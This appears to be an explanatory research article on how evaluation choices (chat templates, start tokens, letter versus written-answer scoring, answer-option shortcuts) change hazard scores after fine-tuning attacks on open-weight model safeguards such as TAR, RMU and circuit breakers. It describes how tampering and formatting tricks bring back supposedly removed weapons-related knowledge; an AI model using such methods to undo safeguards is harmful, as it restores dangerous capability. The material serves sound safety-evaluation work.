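# How prompts, few-shot examples and decoding change measured hazard after tampering with open-weight models

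## What is a post-tampering hazard score, and what produces it?

A post-tampering hazard score measures how much hazardous knowledge or harmful behaviour has come back after researchers attack a language model's safeguard. Developers often train such safeguards into open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and change, and researchers use the score to check how durable the safeguards are. The score depends on both the attack and the test setup. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a model trained to lose hazardous biology knowledge. It scored no better than guessing under the usual test format, but well above that under another format, before anyone had attacked it.

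### Safeguards and tampering

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter prompts and answers and cut off abusive users. These measures stop working once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with a copy can trivially disable safety tools outside the model. Lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights, and developers have three main ways to put it there.

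Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge from a trained model. One unlearning method, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous text while keeping those on ordinary text steady. Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data so that the model never learns from them.

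Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) define tampering in *TamperBench* as changing a model's weights or its internal representations. The most common form is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts the attacker picks. Those texts might be examples of a model complying with harmful requests, to undo refusal training, or papers from the field that the developers tried to remove, to undo unlearning. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of fine-tuning steps (single updates of the weights) have consistently undone the leading safety-training and unlearning methods. Developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands of steps or more, but the best result Casper and colleagues know of from attacks by outside teams is resistance to several hundred.

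Much of the evidence on measurement comes from three defences.

- Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is the method of Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, simulates short fine-tuning attacks during further training, and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard still holds after the simulated attack.
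- RepNoise, which *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced, pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random directions, so that fine-tuning has less to build on. Its training objective also weakens the prediction of harmful text and preserves performance on harmless tasks, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).
- Circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), trains the model so that its activations on harmful material point away from where they pointed before, which derails the harmful answer.

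### Two families of test

Tests of hazardous knowledge mostly use multiple-choice questions. The standard set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. An earlier release had 4,157 questions. In April 2024 the developers dropped some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse, according to a copy of the project's code page at Ecosyste.ms, so scores from before and after that date come from slightly different tests.

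Li and colleagues did not want to publish dangerous questions, so they wrote proxy questions about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the knowledge they were worried about. To check the substitution, they used 122 biology questions that they had set aside while writing the test as too sensitive to release. The models they examined scored about as well on this private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning.

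A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to reason through the steps of building one. The conclusion about low scores assumes that the test draws out whatever knowledge the model has. Most of the problems with post-tampering scores arise when that assumption fails.

The other family of tests measures compliance. The researcher sends the model harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, grades the replies. In StrongREJECT, a widely used test of this kind, the judge decides whether the model refused and rates how convincing and how specific the reply was, each from 1 to 5. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) uses these two ratings because, of the features tested, they most consistently predicted the scores its authors gave by hand. A refusal scores zero whatever its ratings. The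 score for any other reply is the average of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so ratings of 4 and 5 give 0.875. The judge's prompt, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, instructs the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which deliberately biases scores upwards.

*BeaverTails* (2023) supplies question-and-answer pairs with labels for 14 categories of harm. To test RepNoise, its developers had a classifier grade each of the model's answers to BeaverTails questions from 0 to 1 and averaged the grades. Qi and colleagues kept that procedure and added two benchmarks, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench, which report the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. A score of 0.4 can therefore mean different things on different compliance tests. Hossain and colleagues compared how four of these tests respond to tampering, and found that rises in StrongREJECT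 scores correlated with rises in the other three at between 0.54 and 0.71, with results more consistent in the direction of the change than in its size.

Neither StrongREJECT rating requires the judge to check that an answer is correct, so wrong answers can still score high. Hossain and colleagues searched for the attack settings that raised StrongREJECT the most. With no other constraint, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that scored as highly harmful even though its accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%. Because such an inaccurate model would be of little use to an attacker, they counted only attacks that left a model with at least nine-tenths of its general accuracy. Even so, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models they tested, including versions defended with TAR and with circuit breaking.

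Scores from the two families can also move in opposite directions. Qi and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench on an early TAR model that its developers had trained to lose biological weapons knowledge. The model fulfilled 58% of the harmful requests, compared with 22% for the same model without the defence. Qi and colleagues suspect the new training overwrote some of the earlier refusal training. A low WMDP score is evidence about a model's knowledge in one field, but it is little evidence about the model's willingness to help in others.

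### One question on its way to a score

An evaluation harness is software that runs a model on a list of questions and computes a score. The best known is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which Li and colleagues used for WMDP because models are sensitive to wording and they wanted everyone to use the same prompts. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), written by the harness's developers, lists that sensitivity among the main obstacles to comparing results. A harmless stand-in for a WMDP question illustrates the choices involved: "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", with the options A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars and D. Earth.

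The harness first builds the prompt. In the default WMDP format, this is a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a subject, followed by the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researcher can send this text unchanged or wrap it in a chat template, the set of role markers and special tokens that surrounded every message in the chat model's training. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. The template marks the text as a user's message that calls for a reply. Without it, the prompt resembles a fragment of a document.

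The researcher then decides whether to put solved examples before the question. A prompt with examples is called few-shot, and one without them is called zero-shot, which is WMDP's default. Examples give the model a pattern for its answer and may also give it hints about the subject.

The model then processes the prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under letter scoring, the default for WMDP, the model generates no text. The harness compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and records the most probable letter as the model's answer. Suppose that B, the correct answer, gets 4%, the other letters get 2% each, and the remaining 90% is spread over words such as "The" that could start a sentence. The harness records B and marks the question correct, although the model would probably have started writing prose if it had been allowed to generate text.

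If the researcher wants written text, the harness picks tokens one after another, which is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a repeated run gives the same text. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens appear. The researcher can also let the model reason in writing before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought.

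When a model answers in written text, a simple search for a letter, a second language model or a person has to find the answer in it. This extraction can fail even when the model's knowledge is intact. When Hossain and colleagues measured the general abilities of a TAR model, its accuracy had dropped from about 45% to about 18%, and they traced 8 points of that drop to answers that did not follow the requested format. A third approach, cloze scoring, leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Venus", "Mercury", "Mars" and "Earth" as full answers, corrected for length.

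Finally, the harness marks each answer right or wrong and averages the results over all the questions. A compliance test follows the same steps, except that it has no lettered options and uses the judge instead of an answer key.

### Recovery

A score of 45% after an attack means little alone. If the model scored 44% before the attack, the attack did almost nothing, and if the same model without any safeguard scores 46%, the attack undid nearly everything. A measure of recovery puts the three scores together:

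recovery = (attacked − defended) / (undefended − defended)

A recovery of 0 means the attack restored none of the lost score, and 1 means it restored the score to the undefended model's level. With invented scores of 70 for the undefended model, 25 for the defended one and 45 after the attack, recovery is (45 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 0.44.

Tamirisa and colleagues published the scores needed to work this out for several defences of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table uses their WMDP biology accuracies, in per cent. The attacked score is the average over 28 fine-tuning attacks. Min Posterior is a simple unlearning baseline they built for comparison.

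| Defence | Undefended | Defended | Attacked | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 70.5 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 70.5 | 31.2 | 57.7 | 0.67 |
| Min Posterior | 70.5 | 50.4 | 57.2 | 0.34 |

The last two rows show why recovery should never be reported without the underlying scores. After the attacks, the RMU and Min Posterior models had hazard scores within a point of each other. Min Posterior has the better recovery figure only because it had lowered the score so little before the attacks. The averaging also matters, because a real attacker would keep the best of 28 attempts. Tamirisa and colleagues report that two of their attacks, both of which train only a small set of added parameters, still defeated TAR.

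The formula works only if all three scores come from the same harness. The invented model scored 70 originally, 25 after the defence and 45 after the attack. If a second test format gave the defended model 45 before any attack, the model still had knowledge that the first format failed to elicit. A researcher who took the defended score from the first format and the attacked score from the second would report a recovery of 0.44, even though the attack may have done nothing. Using the first format throughout avoids that mistake but still credits the defence with removing 20 points of knowledge that remained in the model.

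Recovery can even fall when the attacked model's score rises. If the second format gives 70 for the undefended model, 45 for the defended one and 55 after the attack, recovery is 10/25, or 0.40. That is slightly lower than before, even though the attacked model now answers ten more questions in every hundred. The attacked score matters most for judging danger, while recovery better describes what the attack contributed.

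### How much of a difference is noise?

Two runs of a test can differ by chance alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating evaluation results as statistical data and reporting their precision. It treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from all the questions that could have been written, so another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 2.7 points either way.

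A gap of 20 points between two formats is more than ten standard errors, so chance in the choice of questions cannot explain it. A gap of 2 points could easily be noise if the two scores came from separate sets of questions. When both formats use the same questions, the researcher can measure the gap more precisely by comparing the answers question by question, because much of the luck in the selection cancels out.

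Scores on smaller tests are less precise. The chemistry test has 408 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points at an accuracy near 28%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that the TAR model scored 29.2% on chemistry before the attacks and 27.6% on average after them, which would make recovery negative. Fine-tuning on hazardous text is unlikely to have reduced the model's knowledge, and chance could easily produce a fall of 1.6 points. Recovery magnifies such errors because it divides by the gap between the undefended and defended scores. In the invented example, the gap on the biology test is 45 points, and the recovery of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.04. In the chemistry case, the gap is under 19 points and the standard error is well over 0.1.

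The standard error covers only the random variation from the choice of questions. Fine-tuning also varies randomly, since the order in which the model sees the attacker's texts can decide whether an attack works. Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks on a TAR model five times each, changing only the random seed. TAR's developers had reported that two of the three failed completely, leaving accuracy near 25%. In the new runs, the best of five attempts exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the undefended model's score. A difference between two published scores may therefore come from the questions, the attack or the harness. Isolating the harness's effect requires testing the same attacked weights on the same questions and changing one setting at a time.

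## Does it matter whether the answer is read from probabilities or from written text?

It does, and the score can move in either direction. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary models multiple-choice cybersecurity questions and read the answers both ways. Google's open-weight Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when they compared the probabilities of the options, but 45.7% when a program searched its written answers. Qwen3.6, another open-weight model, scored 59.2% from probabilities and 85.9% from text. Most gaps were small, with a median of 2.8 points across the eight models that showed one. However, one score alone is not enough to tell whether a model's gap is small or as large as Gemma-4's.

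### Letter scoring

For letter scoring, the harness runs the model once, which gives a number, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(*t*) = exp(*z<sub>t</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*z<sub>v</sub>*)

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the logit of token *t*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The recorded answer is the most probable of the four letters:

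answer = argmax P(ℓ | prompt), for ℓ in {A, B, C, D}

A higher logit always means a higher probability, so ranking the logits gives the same result as ranking the probabilities. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) computes WMDP accuracy this way, using the standard harness.

Letter scoring is fast, doesn't require extracting an answer from text, and produces an answer to every question. It also gives the model no way to refuse. But the score reflects which letter the model would choose if it had to begin with one, even if it would never begin that way. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which uses letter scoring for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, argues that the relative probabilities of the letters stay meaningful in any model that follows instructions reasonably well, including one that would have started with "The answer is".

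Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways letter scoring can go wrong. The most probable first token may not be a letter, or it may be a letter used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", which would be scored as A. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the top token was a valid letter 86% of the time for Qwen-2-7B and 9.5% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B.

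Letter scoring still gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 63.1%, but it gave Gemma-2-9B only 33.9%. Cappelletti and colleagues then began each model's reply with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and compared the probabilities of the letters at that point. Llama-3.1-8B rose only to 68.4%, so the ranking of four improbable letters had already captured most of what it knew, which supports the defence of letter scoring. Gemma-2-9B rose to 72.1%, so ordinary letter scoring had missed most of its knowledge.

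Anyone who has the weights can start the reply in this way, which is called prefilling, because they control all the text that the model continues. It is therefore fair to use prefilling when testing open-weight models. However, Cappelletti and colleagues used ordinary chat models, and the gains could be quite different on an unlearned or attacked model.

### Generated-answer scoring

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply and the harness extracts the chosen option from it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The harness sends the question and the reply to a second language model, which returns a single letter, and records that letter as the answer. A program also extracts a letter from the reply, but the harness uses it only as a fallback. The program tries five text patterns in order, such as "the answer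 is" followed by a letter. If none matches, it takes the last letter that follows the word "answer" or "correct".

Qi and colleagues used a similar procedure for WMDP. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the chosen letter from each reply, or to return E if the reply matched none of the four options. In a separate reading, they first used a text pattern to extract the letter from replies that included the phrase "The correct answer is", and then people did the same task as GPT-4o for the remaining replies. An E counted as a wrong answer in both readings.

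The planet question from earlier, where A was Venus and the correct answer, B, was Mercury, shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose a chat model gives these probabilities to its first token:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| The | 93.0% |
| Mercury | 4.0% |
| A | 1.2% |
| B | 0.9% |
| C | 0.2% |
| D | 0.1% |

Letter scoring picks A (Venus) and marks the question wrong. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "The planet closest to the Sun is Mercury, so the answer is B." An extractor finds B and marks the question right. The four letters together have only 2.4% of the probability, and part of A's share may come from sentences that begin with the word "A". If the harness rescaled the four letters to add up to 100%, A would get 50%, which would look like moderate confidence in Venus.

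Small choices in the letter rule can also change the result. If the model gives another 0.4% to a lower-case "b" and almost nothing to "a", adding the upper-case and lower-case probabilities puts B ahead. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports many cases in which pooling equivalent tokens changed the top answer. The paper describes the harness as adding logits, but its example adds probabilities. The two methods can produce different top answers, and only the sum of probabilities is the chance that the model writes some form of the letter.

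### How often the two methods disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the letter to which six chat models gave the highest probability with the option they chose in their written answers. The table gives the results on MMLU when the prompt told the models to reply with a single letter. These models are old, but few later studies have counted disagreements question by question.

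| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two methods give different answers far more often than the small gap in accuracy suggests. For Mistral-7B v0.1, 15% of the answers differed, but the accuracies were less than a point apart. Cases where only the written answer is right partly cancel out cases where only the answer read from probabilities is right, and differing answers that are both wrong don't affect the gap. Two methods can therefore give a model the same overall hazard score but differ on which hazardous questions it can answer, which matters to anyone who wants to know which topics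 a safeguard has failed to cover.

Refusals caused some of the disagreement. Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so it scored zero there from text, while letter scoring still produced answers. Similarly, if a model knows the answer to a hazard question but declines to give it, it can get credit under letter scoring but not under text scoring. A fine-tuning attack that removes the refusals would then raise the text score sharply and might leave the letter score unchanged. Both results would be accurate, because the attack would have made the model willing to share knowledge it already had.

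### The TAR-Bio experiment

In the best-known case from tampering research, Qi and colleagues tested TAR-Bio-v1, the first public version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR's protection against biological weapons knowledge. In the official WMDP format, with plain text and letter scoring, the model got about 25% on the biology questions, no better than guessing. When they put the same questions in Llama-3's chat template, it mostly replied in free text that did not begin with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and human readers extract the answers. Accuracy was above 45% with either method.

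Nobody had attacked this checkpoint, so the jump of 20 points or more reflects knowledge that the official format had failed to elicit, not recovery. To elicit it, a user would have needed only the chat template, which most people already use to run chat models.

The comparison changed more than one setting at a time. The runs with the chat template also added a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text and which the standard harness left out. Qi and colleagues separated the effects of the template and the token in a further test, using letter scoring throughout. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, in per cent.

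| Prompt | Undefended model | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text (official format) | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Chat template | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Plain text and start token | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Chat template and start token | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

For version 1, adding the start token alone raised the score by almost 16 points, without changing how the harness read the answer. Adding both the template and the token raised it from 24.0% to 35.4%. Written answers to that same prompt scored above 45%, so reading the text added roughly another 10 points. About half of the jump came from the prompt and half from the reading method. All of these differences are too large to be due to chance.

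In the undefended model's column, the letter score fell from 71.1% to 56.5% with the chat template, and to 50.2% with the start token as well. The template leads a chat model to write a sentence, so the first token is a poor place to look for a letter. For this model, letter scoring inside a chat template can therefore distort a measure of recovery. An attacked model that scored 50% in that format would seem to have recovered completely, although the undefended model can reach 73% in another format.

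Comparing both models in the same format better shows how much version 1 had kept. With plain text and the start token, the undefended model scored 48.2 points above chance and version 1 scored 14.8 points above it, or 31% as much. In the official format, that share is zero.

#### Version 2

TAR's developers released a second version after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. They had found that the retain set, the data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities, contained many biology texts. Training on these worked against the unlearning, so the developers removed them and retrained the model. Version 2 showed no jump, staying between 24% and 28% in all four letter-scored formats, and extracting written answers did not raise its score either.

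Version 2's writing had deteriorated even though its safeguard appeared repaired. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of the replies, which is higher when a reference model assigns the text a lower probability. With the chat template and the start token, the format that had exposed version 1, the average perplexity was 59.0 for version 2, compared with 7.1 for version 1 and 6.0 for the undefended model. Many of version 2's replies were nonsense, so its low score on written answers is weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge being tested.

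Fine-tuning then showed that low scores under both methods did not establish that the knowledge was gone. Qi and colleagues raised version 2's accuracy above 60% by fine-tuning it on hazardous biology texts. They also fine-tuned it on the retain set alone, which should not have taught it anything about weapons, and its accuracy still largely returned. They concluded that the information had probably never left the model. Letter scoring and text scoring both depend on the model's output, so both can miss knowledge that a safeguard has blocked from the output without erasing it.

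### Other unlearned models

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, looked at a version of the chat model Zephyr-7B that had gone through RMU. Its most probable next token was one of the four letters on only 37% of WMDP's biology questions. On the rest it was something else, such as the start of an explanation, a refusal or gibberish. The score depends heavily on what the harness does with those questions:

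| Treatment of a first token that is not A, B, C or D | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count the question as wrong | 14.3% |
| Leave the question out | 38.7% |
| Give the credit expected from guessing (25%) | 30.1% |
| Take the most probable of the four letters anyway | 30.2% |

Jang and colleagues report all of these figures except the third, which follows from the first two. They read the 38.7% as some support for the view that unlearning mainly suppresses output. But it covers a selected group of questions, which may be the ones that unlearning affected least. On the remaining 63% of questions, letter scoring gave 25.2%, so the letter rankings showed no sign of hidden knowledge there.

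Jang and colleagues found that the letter scores and the output scores rose and fell together across several unlearning methods. They concluded that the answer format is unlikely to conceal knowledge that remains in unlearned models. Their output scores came from a single token, which had to be a bare letter, rather than from an answer extracted from a full reply, so the finding does not contradict the result for TAR-Bio-v1.

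These figures also show how an attack could raise a score without restoring any knowledge. Suppose a short fine-tuning run taught this RMU model to reply with a letter every time, and it guessed on the questions where it used to produce something else. Its score would rise from 14.3% to about 30% on a harness that counts malformed answers as wrong. With letter scoring, the score would hardly change, which in this case would be a better measure of what the model knows.

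In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found higher accuracy with letter scoring than with written answers, the reverse of the result for TAR-Bio-v1. They put a string of tokens, optimised by a search to bring back unlearned knowledge, before each question. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was then 53.9% by letter scoring, close to the original model's level, but 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. They suspect that the string improved performance on the multiple-choice format and little else. Fine-tuning attacks produced a similar gap between letter scores and cloze scores, mainly in models unlearned with NPO, a method that trains a model away from the texts it should forget.

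In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that would make a model answer correctly, and counted a success when that text was short enough. They applied it to Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning, with three definitions of a correct answer:

- When the right letter only had to beat the other three, unlearning reduced the success rate slightly.
- When the right letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, both RMU and NPO reduced it a great deal.
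- When the model had to write out the text of the right answer, RMU reduced the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

The contrast between the first two results suggests that unlearning lowers the probability of all four letters without fully scrambling their order. *Leak@k* (2025) has evidence that fits this. It added a fifth option to WMDP's biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and ranked the options by the probability of their content. The original model chose the new option 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. A forced choice among A to D cannot show this shift, so a researcher who sees only that result cannot tell whether a model is guessing or has learned to abstain. The forced choice is still useful for estimating what an attacker could get, since an attacker would not accept "I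 don't know" either.

### Errors in reading written answers

Text scoring is closer to how people use a model, but it brings in mistakes of its own. If the harness can extract an answer from a share *e* of the replies, and a share *a* of those answers is correct, then

score = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *c*

where *c* is the credit for a reply with no readable answer. Different harnesses set *c* differently, and some drop unreadable replies from the calculation and report *a* on its own.

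Dropping unreadable answers can produce very misleading scores. On a test that asks for the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so the model scored 100% under the test's rule, which counts only readable answers, but 0.2% when all 1,000 questions were counted. With a more flexible extractor and standard settings, it scored 70.9%.

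Some other harnesses guess when they can't extract an answer. The official code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, picks a random letter in that case, according to *ABCD* (2026). Under that rule, a model whose replies were all unreadable would score about 25% on a four-option hazard test, which is the score developers hope to see after unlearning. Setting *c* to zero makes the failure visible. A text score well below 25%, like the RMU model's 14.3%, usually means that the model is refusing or not following the format, because a model that only lacked the knowledge would still guess right about a quarter of the time.

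The extractor itself can also be wrong:

- **It may miss correct answers.** Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when Berriche and colleagues required its whole reply to match the answer, and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with it.
- **It may pick up the wrong letter.** On another test in their study, the extractor took the first option letter in the reply. Primus-Merged wrote explanations instead of bare letters, and it ended up 48 points behind comparable models.
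- **It may never see the answer.** One harness stopped the model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so the harness cut it off and recorded empty replies. Removing that limit and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised the score by 85.9 points.

Simple pattern matching is a weak way to extract answers from written text. Wang and colleagues compared extraction methods against human labels on opinion-survey questions. String matching was right 55% of the time, and a language model given no examples was right 35% of the time. After fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled replies, the same model reached 99%. Extraction is easier on factual tests. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that medium and large models often had almost no formatting failures on multiple-choice questions, although pattern matching still understated many models' performance across the paper's tests.

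A capable extractor such as GPT-4o brings the opposite risk, because it sees the question along with the reply and may know the answer. If the reply is vague, it could pick the correct option when the tested model had not really chosen one. Human readers could make the same mistake, but most of them could not answer WMDP questions unaided. Human extraction also put TAR-Bio-v1 above 45%, so GPT-4o's own knowledge is unlikely to explain the result.

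### Which method suits which model

Letter scoring on plain text is usually the better choice for a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that such models often produce replies that are hard to interpret, which is partly why researchers adopted probability scoring. A chat template is unlikely to help a model that was not trained on one.

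A chat model can write out its answer, so its main score should come from written answers, generated in its own chat template with enough room to finish. If that takes too much compute, a reasonable substitute is to prefill the start of the reply and compare the probabilities of the answer letters. On three ordinary benchmarks, Cappelletti and colleagues found that this did about as well as extracting answers from free text, and sometimes better. Comparing letter probabilities without the prefill can also work well, as it did for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the researcher has to check the results against written answers for each model.

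Unlearned and attacked models need to be tested with both methods, because the safeguard or the attack may have changed how the model answers as well as what it knows. If only the letter score is high, the model may have knowledge that it cannot yet use in written answers, and further fine-tuning might enable it to do so. If only the text score is high, as with TAR-Bio-v1, the model can already answer and the letter score underestimates what it knows. The higher score is the safer estimate of hazard, provided that the gap is larger than chance would explain and the extractor reads the written answers correctly.

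Those scores are much easier to interpret alongside the shares of replies that begin with a valid letter, refuse or are unreadable. *RA²* (2026), a study of unlearning, reports one such figure alongside its multiple-choice results: the proportion of written replies that were empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. Models treated with two of the older unlearning methods in its comparison produced broken text throughout that part of the evaluation. A low hazard score for a model in that state mostly indicates that it has stopped working, and an attacker's first few steps of fine-tuning may be enough to get it working again.

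## Does showing the answer options overstate recovery?

Showing the answer options can overstate recovery, because a model that sees four options may pick the right one without knowing the answer. If an attack makes the model better at this, the higher score looks like recovered knowledge. The clearest case is in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with most of the hazardous biology removed. One kind of tampering raised those models' scores when the options were visible but not when they were hidden. There is much less evidence that fine-tuning has the same effect.

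### Right answers without the knowledge

The correct option in a multiple-choice test is often the most careful and detailed one. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option on WMDP's biology questions gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. Other tests have similar weaknesses. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites a case where a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no rules, scored almost 80% on the TruthfulQA benchmark without being given the questions.

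The longest-option rule alone could produce a large false recovery. Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR model scored 24.0% on biology, against 70.5% for the undefended model. If an attack taught the TAR model only to choose the longest option, its score would rise to about 46%. Recovery would then be (46 − 24.0)/(70.5 − 24.0), or 0.47, although the model had regained no knowledge. If the model had already used the rule before the attack, it would have scored about 46% then too, and recovery would correctly be zero. Shortcuts therefore inflate recovery mainly when the attack changes how much the model relies on them.

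Researchers look for shortcuts by showing a model the answer options without the question. When O'Brien and colleagues did this, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 probably hadn't memorised the test questions, because its training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP's release. All three models were right on the same 405 questions, or 32% of the test. If their correct answers had been unrelated, they would have all been right on only about 14%, so the shortcuts seem to be concentrated in particular questions. O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 the shortcut questions and the other 868 the "robust" subset.

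A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using knowledge, because many options are complete statements and a model that knows the subject can recognise the true one. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives an example from Ukraine's exam for judges, where two options differ by a single word and only someone who knows the civil code could tell which is the real law. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also separates success without the question from the presence of shortcuts. Models had much higher accuracy on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly lower accuracy on questions the toolkit flagged as containing a shortcut.

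### Models with the hazardous text filtered out

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, which let them compare models that differed only in their data. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens from web pages in the main stage, then on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more science and instructions in the final stage. One model's data was unfiltered. For the strong-filter model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, mostly technical terms from biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage and 9% in the final stage. For the weak-filter model, they filtered the main-stage data the same way, but in the final stage they removed a document with two or more listed terms only if a classifier also gave it a high score.

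The filtering did little damage to other abilities. Average accuracy on four general tests was 56.1% for the unfiltered model and 55.5% for the strong-filter model. The table shows the pre-attack results, in per cent, on WMDP's biology questions with the options visible.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
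| Strong filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |

On the full test, the strong-filter model appears to have kept a good deal of hazardous knowledge. Part of its score comes from the shortcut questions, almost half of which it answered correctly. But filtering lowered the score on those questions by 24 points, and on the robust ones by less than 9. If the shortcut questions measured only exam technique, removing biology texts from the training data should have barely changed the score on them. They probably also measure some knowledge, so dropping them discards useful evidence.

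#### How robust is the robust subset?

Some shortcuts remain in the robust subset, because a question was removed only if all three models answered it correctly without seeing it. Subtracting those 405 questions from each model's correct answers shows that Llama 3.3 70B still got about 34% of the remaining questions right from the options alone, Llama 4 Scout 29% and OLMo 2 32B 27%. The strong-filter model scored 34.7% with the questions visible, hardly better than Llama 3.3 without them. A score of 35% on this subset is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept hazardous knowledge.

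A stronger model may also find shortcuts that the filtering models missed. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options from 11,990 legal exam questions, in eight shuffled orders, and dropped the questions it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions from the options alone, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used for the filtering, scored 51.5%. Most of the other models gained little from the options after Ovcharov corrected for their tendency to favour certain answer positions. If hazard tests behave in the same way, removing the questions that today's 8-billion-parameter models can answer from the options alone may leave shortcuts that more capable open-weight models can use.

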